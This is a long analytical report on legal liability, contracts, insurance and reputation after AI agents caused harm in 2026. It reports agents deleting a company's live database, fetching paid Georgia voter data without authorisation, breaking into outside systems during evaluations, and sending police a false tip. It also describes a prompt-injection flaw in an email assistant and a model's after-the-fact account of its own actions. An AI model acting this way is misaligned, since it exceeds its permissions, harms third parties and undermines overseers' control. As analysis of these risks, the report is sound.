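In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in tort for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot, though people often cite the case as proof that a company must honour what its AI promises. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and carelessly gave him misleading information through the chatbot, and that he relied on it and lost money. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, puts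 the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest and fees made up the rest of the award.

*Moffatt* is good support for attributing a chatbot's words to the company that uses it. It is weaker support for a claim by a stranger whose system an agent has broken into, because the stranger did not rely on anything the company said. The stranger needs an ordinary negligence claim, which limits recovery for financial loss. Also, a small-claims tribunal decided *Moffatt*, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

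### When an agent exceeds its task

PocketOS is a small American company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Raj reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token, or digital key, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

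Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers, which are rental firms, lost reservations, and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars. These firms would normally claim against PocketOS first. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from Railway, Cursor's maker or Anthropic, if their terms allow it. It would argue that a key made for web domains should never have been able to delete a database, and that the model should have asked before deleting. Those companies would reply that PocketOS left the key where its agent could find it. Crane said PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

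When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That statement is weak evidence, though a claimant would want a jury to hear it. A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account, which may not match what caused the action. The record of the agent's commands, and of the files and instructions in its context, is much more reliable.

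Raj mentions an earlier case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of the startup SaaStr. After that, a deployer or supplier would struggle to claim that nobody would have expected a coding agent to delete a database.

Individuals are harder to blame. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system had asked it only for a place in a class, and few people would expect that request to lead to hacking. His position would be worse if he found out how the agent had got the place and kept the place anyway, because keeping it would be his own decision.

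### When a site's owner has refused access

A ban creates the most legal risk for a company that runs agents from its own servers. Suppose a price-comparison business uses logins that customers have shared to send agents into the members' area of an online shop, and the shop writes to tell it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that under *Facebook v. Power Ventures* a site can revoke a third party's access even when account holders have agreed to it. If the business continues after the letter, its access is unauthorised under the CFAA. *Amazon v. Perplexity* would not help the business much, because the business runs the agents itself and contacts the shop from its own servers.

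The letter also provides the evidence of intent that the laboratory cases lack. Managers who read it and keep the agents running have chosen to enter a system they know is closed to them. A claimant might therefore find it easier to win a CFAA case over a routine dispute about prices than over the attack on Hugging Face. The business would be safer if its agents read only pages open to everyone.

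A shopper who uses an agent at home is more likely to lose an account or face a contract claim. Section 14 suggests that an agent's click on "I agree" can bind the shopper to a ban on bots that the shopper never saw. WSGR Data Advisor lists other claims that site owners could try, including trespass to chattels, tortious interference and breach of the federal ban on bypassing copyright protections. A single purchase by an agent would not count as trespass to a computer in California, where the state's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the claim requires actual or threatened damage to the system or the way it works.

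Some owners charge for access instead of refusing it. Anthropic was using Claude internally on a statistics project when the model retrieved, without paying, voter statistics that the state of Georgia normally sells, according to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*. Claude found from an archived copy of a state website that a public dashboard issued access tokens to visitors, and it requested one without being told to. It did not enter the voter registration system.

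Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it could not blame a supplier. It could argue that the dashboard did little to restrict access, since it gave tokens to visitors. The state's obvious loss is the unpaid fee, which it might recover without proving a computer crime. A claim about copyright protections would be difficult because vote totals are facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* reports that Anthropic told the state and the White House weeks before the public learned that Georgia was involved. Such prompt notice would help a deployer show that it took the problem seriously once it knew.

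### When an attacker takes control

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* traces the theft to June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded tampered software. The National's *Binance says fake job interview and internal AI tool used* (2026) adds that the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance detected the problem and replaced the computer, but the attack had exposed who worked on the team.

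In September another engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The attackers began moving money nine days later and were still withdrawing it nearly four hours after the first theft.

Binance blamed several things, including "compromised internal AI tooling", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. That phrase could describe an agent making its own choices or an ordinary assistant with broad permissions. For liability, the tool's permissions probably matter more than whether it made its own choices. According to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*, the attackers used the tool and the compromised computer to obtain credentials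 and permissions linked to the wallets.

The thieves are liable, but the FBI blames a North Korean state group, so victims have little hope of collecting from them. North Korea denies involvement. Binance has promised to absorb the loss, and about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by early November.

If Binance had refused to pay, customers could have relied on their contracts or argued that it guarded their assets carelessly. A stranger's crime sometimes relieves a careless defendant of liability, but usually not when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. Binance had detected 57 suspected North Korean threats that year, so it could hardly call an attack unforeseeable. Its better defence is that the malware was new and its security software did not recognise it. That explains how the attackers got into one engineer's computer, but not why they could reach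 the wallets from there.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary, one hostile message could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. Asking for a summary isn't careless, and only the assistant's maker could fix the flaw, which it did. If a law firm lost client documents this way, the clients would probably sue the firm for choosing the assistant, and the firm would try to recover its losses from the maker.

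### When the permission is in dispute

The security startup Cathedral set out to get into the systems of Anthropic, which runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral's researchers failed after trying for a few days, then deployed AI agents. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts, internal messages, and contact details for some customers and partners.

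Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Since Cathedral clearly intended to access the systems, a lawsuit would be about whether it had permission.

If the programme's rules allowed Cathedral in, an incomplete report afterwards looks more like a breach of the programme's terms than hacking. If the rules excluded suppliers' software, or required testers to stop once they had proved a flaw, Cathedral would find it harder to defend what its agents read. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but private claimants can still sue.

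Anthropic also could not give permission to test anyone else's computers. If the agents entered the software suppliers' systems, the suppliers could say they never agreed to a test. Cathedral notified them afterwards, but that does not count as consent.

The customers and partners whose details Cathedral reached might also complain about Anthropic. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, told reporters that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Anthropic can reply that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

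A human tester can testify about where they stopped, but a company that sends agents will struggle to prove that it kept access to a minimum unless it has a record of every file the agents opened.

### The deployer's choices as evidence

Lowenstein Sandler expects that after an incident, regulators, claimants and insurers will ask which system acted, under whose authority and with what permissions. Most of the answers will depend on choices the deployer made long before the incident.

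**Credentials and permissions** are often where fault is easiest to show. Romano recommends least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access it needs. A claimant's lawyer could ask why PocketOS's coding agent could read a key that allowed it to delete the company's database. A deployer that regularly reviewed its agents' keys and removed the unnecessary ones could show that it had taken care, even if it missed one.

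**Approval steps** can prevent serious harm, but somebody who approves hundreds of actions a day will stop reading them, and the timestamps may show that the approvals came too quickly for the person to have read them. Each approval also records a human decision. If an employee lets an agent log in with a password that obviously belongs to a stranger, the company can no longer claim that nobody intended the access.

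Logs are of limited use if nobody reads them. In a later advisory, Lowenstein Sandler warns that logs may prove what happened only after the damage is done. They may also show that a warning went unread for weeks. Having no logs is usually worse, for both deployers and developers. The firm advises companies to check that their logs distinguish people's actions from those of agents.

The firm also advises companies to test that they can shut an agent down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that he was responding to incidents in which Anthropic's agents sent police a false tip and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. A claimant could cite Nadella's opinion against a business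 that had no way to stop its agent, though the opinion is not a legal standard.

A court wouldn't expect a private person to keep logs or hold quarterly reviews, but it might still consider them careless for giving an agent a banking password that its task doesn't require.

### Developer or deployer

The main argument for making developers liable is that they, unlike deployers, can examine and retrain the model. *How we measure alignment* describes tests in realistic workplaces of whether OpenAI's agents bypass explicit denials, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions. A developer can also learn from failures at many customers, whereas a company like PocketOS sees mainly its own.

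Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model that tends to guess when it should check, and this costs each of them an average of $500 a year. No business would sensibly spend more than $500 a year to protect itself. The developer could spend up to $5 million a year fixing the model before the fix cost more than the businesses' combined losses, but it has less reason to do so if its customers bear those losses.

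The argument for making deployers liable is that they control what the agent can access and profit from its work. OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every possible environment, and a developer doesn't know what keys a customer has left in its files. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. When the problem is a key that grants too much access, the deployer will usually be that party, since replacing the key may take only an hour of an engineer's time.

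A developer's published warnings could help either the developer or its customer. Anthropic, for example, could cite its published findings on its model's recklessness to argue that a business customer knew the danger and should have restricted the agent. The customer could reply that Anthropic knew about the fault and sold the model anyway.

A developer may also be an agent in the legal sense, even though its software can't be. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against a maker of hiring software, on the theory that the maker acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling came early in the case and depended on the wording of anti-discrimination laws, so it is only a little help to a hacked company.

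For an outsider, the deployer is probably the better first defendant. It chose what the agent could reach, and it should know which model it was using and hold at least some of the records. The developer should share the cost when the agent did something that sensible restrictions would not have prevented. Suing the deployer first works badly when the deployer is small. A startup that has just lost its database may be unable to pay anyone, and its customers would then have to prove a case against a developer they have never dealt with.

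## Contracts and insurance: who bears the loss in the end

A court can decide whether a hacked company gets compensation and which defendant owes it. Contracts and insurance determine who ultimately bears the loss, often without a court ruling.

A contract normally binds only the parties that signed it. Suppose a developer's terms make a travel company responsible for everything its booking agent does, and the agent wrecks a hotel's reservation system. The hotel never agreed to those terms, so it can still sue the developer for the whole loss. If the hotel wins, the developer can ask the travel company to reimburse it. But if the travel company has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss despite its contract.

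### What an evaluation contract must settle

The contract between Anthropic and Irregular does not appear to be public, but the incidents show that it needed to say which company was responsible for each check. Irregular provided the test environment and chose the name of the fictional target, while Anthropic's prompt set no limits on targets. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. If the contract assigned a check to neither company, each can blame the other for not making it.

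| Clause | What it should settle | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | Which machines the agent may attack, listed by network address | A fictional target shared its name with a real company |
| Isolation | Who tests every route to the internet, when, and who sees the result | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open |
| Monitoring and stopping | Who watches live, and who can end a run without the other's consent | The earliest known intrusion, in January, came to light in August |
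| Notice | How quickly each party tells the other, and who tells outsiders | Anthropic told Irregular four days after finding the first suspicious transcripts |
| Indemnity | Which failures oblige one party to cover the other's losses | Both the open connection and the model's behaviour contributed |
| Liability cap | The most that one party can recover, and which claims are exempt | An outsider's loss can far exceed the price of a test |
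| Audit and evidence | Who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may inspect them | AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning |

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model. Before a run, the evaluator should have the model try to break out of the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise is solvable. The evaluator should use the prompt to instruct the model to stay off the internet, not just tell it that it has no access. If a run goes beyond its scope, a live monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

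Companies could turn most of these practices into contract clauses, but they would need to word them more exactly. For example, Anthropic wants somebody to verify the isolation before every evaluation but only implies that this is the evaluator's job. The practices also don't specify who pays if one of them fails. An affected organisation could not enforce them as a contract, but if an evaluator had promised to run a check, the organisation could cite that promise as evidence that a careful evaluator would have run the check.

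If an evaluator such as Irregular, which tests models for several developers, learns of a fault through one client's test, a confidentiality clause might prevent it from warning its other clients. The contract should allow those warnings, and should let either party alert an affected organisation without waiting for the other's approval.

Companies often write security clauses to protect their own information. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), for example, apply to the people and systems that handle confidential data for its subcontractors. An evaluator could keep a developer's information secure and still let an agent attack a third party, so an evaluation contract needs separate terms covering harm to third parties.

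The most obvious way to divide indemnities is for each party to cover failures in what it controls, with the evaluator answering for the network and the developer for the prompt and the model's behaviour. This division is hard to apply to the Irregular incidents, which required both an open connection and an agent willing to attack. The parties could instead agree in advance what percentage of a loss each would bear. Alternatively, the developer could cover everything except losses from the evaluator's gross negligence, which would give evaluators some of the protection that Ramakrishnan wants the law to provide. A developer might accept this if it relies on the evaluator and wants it to stay in business.

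Contracts often cap liability at the fees paid. That may be reasonable when a supplier delivers a poor report, but the cost of a break-in does not depend on the price of the test. Parties can exempt indemnities from the cap or set a higher cap for them. Courts also refuse to enforce some caps. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

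### Platform terms

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that when an agent misuses a platform, the most immediate legal claim may be breach of the platform's own terms. The platform usually doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness, only that its user broke the agreement. GitHub reportedly confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its terms.

GitHub's staff spent time suspending the agent's account, working with AISI to remove what the agent had posted, and notifying affected users, but damages for that time would probably be small. The maintainer whom the agent pressured would struggle to sue for breach of GitHub's terms, because they are an agreement between GitHub and each user. AISI could argue that it never accepted those terms because the agent opened the account, but section 14 of UETA would probably bind it in an American court.

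Package registries such as PyPI can also remove an agent's uploads and close its account. A cloud host has more power over an evaluator, because all of the evaluator's tests may run on its servers. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms, Google Cloud can suspend a customer that fails to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours. SAMexpert, a site about software licensing, notes that Microsoft's policy covers all its online services, from email to hosted AI models. An evaluator that lost its cloud account for a month might lose more in business than it would owe in damages.

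### What AI vendors promise

Large AI vendors' standard terms leave customers with most of the risk from an agent's actions. Big customers can often negotiate better terms.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its personal agents, called dots, and related features do on their behalf. Users must also set limits and supervision suited to the task. OpenAI indemnifies API and enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The service terms contain no similar indemnity for break-ins, and none of any kind for beta services. OpenAI's business terms also exclude indirect and consequential damages on both sides, according to an extract that ConductAtlas captured in August.

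Google Cloud's service terms make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for the access it has and for supervising it. Google also offers an indemnity for intellectual property claims over "Generated Output", which under its terms does not include an agent's actions. If an agent broke into a publisher's database and copied an article into a report, the indemnity might cover the report but would not cover the break-in. Google limits its liability to $25,000 for products it has not yet fully released, with a few exceptions such as fraud.

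Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic will defend customers against intellectual property claims over their paid use of its services. For most other claims, neither side can recover more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can recover lost profits, business or data. A company that spends $5,000 a month on Claude could therefore recover at most $60,000, even if it proved that Anthropic was negligent.

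These exclusions would remove much of a claim like the one PocketOS might bring over its deleted database, since the company lost data and probably business. But if PocketOS used Claude only through Cursor, it may not have had a contract with Anthropic. Without one, Anthropic's cap would not directly limit a negligence claim by PocketOS, although the economic loss rule still might.

Anthropic's cap does not apply to indemnities, and this could hurt customers more than it helps them. A customer must cover Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's use of the service in violation of Anthropic's usage policy. Suppose a shop asks its agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent hacks one. Anthropic could argue that the shop used the service to hack, and ask the shop to pay the supplier's whole claim. The shop would answer that it asked only for price research and that the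 hacking was the model's fault. It could also rely on an exception for claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of the terms or violation of law, but supplying a poorly trained model may be neither.

The cap could also matter if the supplier recovered everything from the shop. The shop would normally ask Anthropic for a share, and Anthropic would reply that the cap covers negligence claims related to the terms. So the supplier, which is not a party to the contract, may be able to recover more from Anthropic than Anthropic's own customer can.

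Customers may not get a public ruling on these questions, because most disputes under Anthropic's terms go to private arbitration. The arbitration takes place in Dublin for customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and in San Francisco for everyone else.

Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, but this promise would not cover a break-in either. According to SAMexpert, customers that use a covered product with configurable instructions or safety systems must follow Microsoft's published safeguards to keep the protection, even if they don't change the default settings. SAMexpert also reports that in June 2026 Microsoft dropped the copyright commitment designation from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing it.

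The terms change often, so a customer should keep a dated copy. Google Cloud first added terms for AI agents in April 2025. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to agents and changed the indemnification clause to include breaches that involve them. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* lists a 15 November clarification of its responsible-use terms for AI.

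### How a $10 million loss could move

Suppose an agent under test gets out through an open connection and causes a manufacturer $10 million of losses. The manufacturer sues the developer and the evaluator, wins against both, and collects the whole sum from the developer because it has more money. All the figures here are invented:

- The evaluator had promised to check the network and to cover losses from a failure to do so, up to a cap of $3 million.
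- The evaluator's liability policy has a deductible of $250,000, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays itself.
- The developer's liability policy has a $1 million deductible.
- Both liability policies have limits high enough to cover the rest.
- The manufacturer has its own cyber policy, which pays at most $5 million.

The table shows who bears the $10 million in four versions of the case, excluding legal costs. In the third, the evaluator can pay only $1 million. In the fourth, the manufacturer fails to prove a claim, perhaps because of the economic loss rule, and turns to its own insurer.

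| Who bears the loss | Both liability insurers pay | An exclusion defeats the developer's cover | Exclusions defeat both companies' cover | The manufacturer has no valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 million | $7 million | $9 million | $0 |
| Developer's insurer | $6 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Evaluator | $250,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| Evaluator's insurer | $2.75 million | $2.75 million | $0 | $0 |
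| Manufacturer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
| Manufacturer's insurer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

A single exclusion costs the developer $6 million, even though it was the evaluator that failed to make the check. Raising the evaluator's cap to $10 million would help the developer only if the evaluator's insurance covered the extra amount. Otherwise, the developer would still recover only the $1 million that the evaluator has. A developer should therefore ask to see the evaluator's insurance policy rather than rely only on its promise to pay.

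Many liability policies exclude liability that a company took on only by contract. The insurer may still have to pay if a court would have held the evaluator liable even without the contract, but an evaluator that promised more than the law required could owe the developer money that its insurance will not cover.

### Which policy might respond

First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding its servers. Third-party insurance pays claims that others bring against the policyholder, and often its legal fees too. A hacked company would first turn to its first-party cover. If it sued a developer, the developer would need third-party cover.

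| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely difficulty after an agent's intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, first-party | Investigation, recovery, ransom payments and interrupted business | An agent that had permission may not count as a security breach |
| Cyber, third-party | Claims and legal costs after a failure of the policyholder's security | The agent broke into somebody else's system |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' claims over faulty technology or services | A developer's internal test may not be a service to a customer |
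| General liability | Bodily injury, damage to physical property, and listed wrongs such as libel | Standard forms do not treat electronic data as physical property |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders, and some claims against the company itself | It does not normally pay the hacked organisation's claim |

Most cyber policies are written to cover losses caused by a security event. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, argues that most require an unauthorised human attacker or malicious code from such an attacker, so Hugging Face might not be covered for the attack. He quotes no policy to support this. Many policies refer simply to unauthorised access, and the agents' use of stolen credentials on private servers fits that description well. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*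 (2026), the head of cyber at the insurer QBE similarly says that losses remain covered when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

Hugging Face has cyber insurance, according to Rosanes, but has not disclosed a claim. An insurance payout would not necessarily protect OpenAI from a lawsuit, because an insurer that pays a loss can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused it. Hugging Face's insurer might want to sue even though Hugging Face does not. Policies generally forbid policyholders from giving up that right after a loss, so Hugging Face could breach its policy by promising never to sue OpenAI. The insurer would face the same legal obstacles as Hugging Face, including the economic loss rule.

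Cover is much less certain when a company's own agent causes the damage using access it was given. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the example of PocketOS, where an agent caused the loss without any attacker or malware, and the most recent surviving backup was three months old. Some cyber policies cover accidental system failures as well as attacks, and whether a company like PocketOS gets paid could depend on having that cover.

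Claims Journal describes a case that is harder to classify. A company asks an agent to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data, as in an ordinary breach. Because the company gave the agent access, an insurer could deny that any access was unauthorised. The company would reply that it had authorised the agent only to fix the flaws.

E&O insurance is the natural policy for an evaluator, because testing models is a service it sells. OpenAI's July test is harder to fit under such a policy, because OpenAI was testing its own models for itself and Hugging Face would not be claiming as a dissatisfied customer. A developer that runs risky tests needs a policy that expressly covers internal research and harm to strangers.

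Standard general liability forms in the United States have largely excluded harm to data and software for two decades, and the harm in the attacks of 2026 was mostly of that kind. General liability insurance would be more useful if an agent shut down hospital equipment and injured patients.

D&O policies protect directors and officers when shareholders or regulators sue them over their decisions. They matter most when the company cannot pay on its directors' behalf. Delaware law, for instance, does not let a company reimburse directors for settling claims that shareholders bring in the company's name, but insurance can cover the settlement.

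Some costs cannot be insured. California law forbids insurance for penalties or restitution when the state's Attorney General sues under the Unfair Competition Law. Nor can a policy require the insurer to defend the policyholder against such a claim. OpenAI will therefore probably have to pay for much of its own defence against California, and for any penalties.

### Whose intention counts

Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. When an agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes, the insurer might argue that the intrusion was deliberate. *When AI goes off-script*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, observes that OpenAI's agent took the most efficient route to its goal rather than malfunctioning.

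The exclusion for intentional acts normally depends on what the insured company or its staff intended, and a software agent is not an insured person. California's insurance code bars cover for a policyholder's wilful acts, but not for negligence by the policyholder, its agents (in the ordinary legal sense) or others. This rule would not usually bar cover for a company that carelessly ran a dangerous test.

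The closest precedent is *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), in which a construction company faced a claim that it had negligently hired and supervised an employee who sexually abused a student. The California Supreme Court held that the claim could involve an accident under the company's insurance policy, even though the employee had acted deliberately. A developer could make the same argument about negligent supervision of an AI agent, and its case would be easier because the agent is not a person.

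This gives claimants a financial reason to plead negligence. If Hugging Face proved that OpenAI's staff intended the break-in, it would have a strong CFAA case but might be unable to collect from OpenAI's insurer. Losing access to the insurance hardly matters if the defendant is a rich developer, but a small evaluator's policy may be the only money available. Many policies apply the exclusion only after a final court decision, so the insurer would often pay the defendant's lawyers until then and might fund a settlement.

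Gervais and Nay propose treating an AI's conduct as intentional. If courts also attributed that intent to the company for insurance purposes, the company could lose its cover. A legislature that adopted the proposal could avoid this by applying it only to liability and not to insurance law.

Insurers can also refuse to pay if the policyholder gave them false information when it bought the cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A developer that tells an insurer all its tests run offline, without checking, risks losing its cover in the same way.

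### The new AI exclusions

Most existing policies do not mention AI, so their wording neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes losses that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover. American courts generally interpret real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court refused to apply a traditional war exclusion to the drug maker Merck's losses from NotPetya, a malware attack that the United States blamed on Russia. An insurer that wants to exclude losses from agents therefore has good reason to say so explicitly in the policy.

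In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk business that writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) arising out of generative AI.
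- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

The definition of generative AI in CG 40 47, which the law firm Cohen Seglias quotes, covers any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model almost certainly qualifies. The exclusion applies to injury arising out of the AI, whether or not the AI's content caused it, which weakens any argument by a policyholder that a break-in is an action and not content. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing cause.

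General liability policies rarely cover pure data loss, so CG 40 47 would have made little difference to Hugging Face or OpenAI in July. It would make a large difference if an agent disabled a factory's safety system and injured workers at another company. Negligence claims are most likely to succeed for that kind of harm, so a business could lose its cover where its legal exposure is greatest.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It covers any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, the exclusion could remove cover for a company that uses no AI itself. If somebody else's agent stole the company's customer records and the customers sued its directors for poor security, the insurer could refuse the claim because it arose from another party's use of AI.

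It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Rosanes reports that many state regulators approved the ISO forms after Verisk filed them in July 2025, but approval only permits an insurer to use a form. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance startup Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that lose theirs, so he had a commercial reason to predict this.

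The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover by revising definitions and basic policy wording, which can be harder to notice than a new form with AI in its title. Each insurer may also narrow its own type of policy, assuming that another type will cover the loss. A company with cyber, E&O, general liability and D&O policies can then find that none covers a particular loss.

### AI cover and changes since July

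Some insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. Claims Journal lists products from Armilla AI, Munich Re (aiSure) and AXA XL, which cover risks such as a model performing badly, inventing facts or infringing intellectual property. Rosanes thinks no product on the market was designed for an escape on the scale of OpenAI's.

Testudo's planned policy would cover a deployer for third parties' financial losses from negligent errors in AI outputs, as well as for injury, property damage and unintended disclosure of protected data. But the insurer and the deployer could disagree over whether breaking into a server counts as an "output". Google avoids a similar dispute by excluding agents' actions from its own definition. Testudo also planned not to insure AI developers or companies that customise models to build their own systems, so many businesses that build agents would need another insurer.

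The July disclosures have so far led cyber insurers to review their policy wording more than to withdraw cover. A late-August Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal and based on accounts from eight executives at major companies and from analysts, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their wording. Most are clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE has been adding protection for some AI risks, and Beazley says it is developing new cover.

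Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. An insurer might classify the result as a business loss instead of a cyber event, which could leave deployers without cover in ordinary cases of overreach. A deployer renewing its policy should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers losses caused by an authorised agent that exceeds its instructions.

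Insurers also worry that a single model could cause losses at many companies at once. An insurer can usually assume that most of its customers won't have a fire on the same day, but thousands of them may use the same model. Munich Re put the whole cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, while the research firm GlobalData estimated $22.2 billion. The Binance theft, at about $6.34 billion, equalled 29% to 42% of the market, depending on the estimate. Insurers have few past claims over AI agents to learn from, so they have little basis for estimating how often a loss on that scale could happen or what to charge for covering it.

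## Reputation and disclosure to investors

Insurance seldom compensates a company for customers who leave because they no longer trust it. These losses are hard to measure because customers rarely give their reasons, and a fast-growing company can lose many customers while its revenue still rises. The best evidence is what customers, partners, staff, officials and investors did after July 2026.

### Customers

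Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue therefore grew 47% in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed its agents' break-ins, compared with about 144% in the quarter before. The 144% is calculated from the second-quarter revenue and the first-half total of $16.3 billion in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

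The slowdown has several possible causes besides the break-ins. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention and claims of a seasonal dip. He also thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. If break-ins were driving customers away, OpenAI should have suffered more, because its agents did more damage. OpenAI has not published quarterly accounts that would settle the question. Its reported revenue of about $13 billion for 2025 predates the attack.

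Anthropic's clearest loss of a large customer followed a dispute over military use and had nothing to do with the intrusions. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August and another upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in September. A cautious buyer who left in September could have been reacting to the dispute or to the intrusions.

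No customer is publicly known to have left OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins. Anthropic would be vulnerable if a large customer left, because two business customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### Partners, staff and officials

Hugging Face stayed on good terms with OpenAI, at least at first. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July quoted Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders. The attack did not deter Nvidia from agreeing to buy Hugging Face two months later. It is not public whether Irregular has lost clients. Irregular may have more at stake than the developers, because it sells the ability to run tests safely and has only a small number of buyers.

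Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in the run-up to the company's share sale, warning that the leading developers are "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, he had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. His warning was about the race to build more powerful AI, so it doesn't show that staff left Anthropic because of the break-ins.

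The effect on officials is much easier to establish, because the attorneys general, the California lawsuit and the European Commission's inquiries all cite the intrusions as a reason for acting.

### How the companies told the public

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the break-ins | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it | Anthropic, in a review that it began after OpenAI's disclosure |
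| First public account | Named Hugging Face and explained what the test was for | Described three incidents without naming the organisations |
| What came out later | Warnings from May onwards, and the decision to restart the tests | A fourth incident and a deleted user account |

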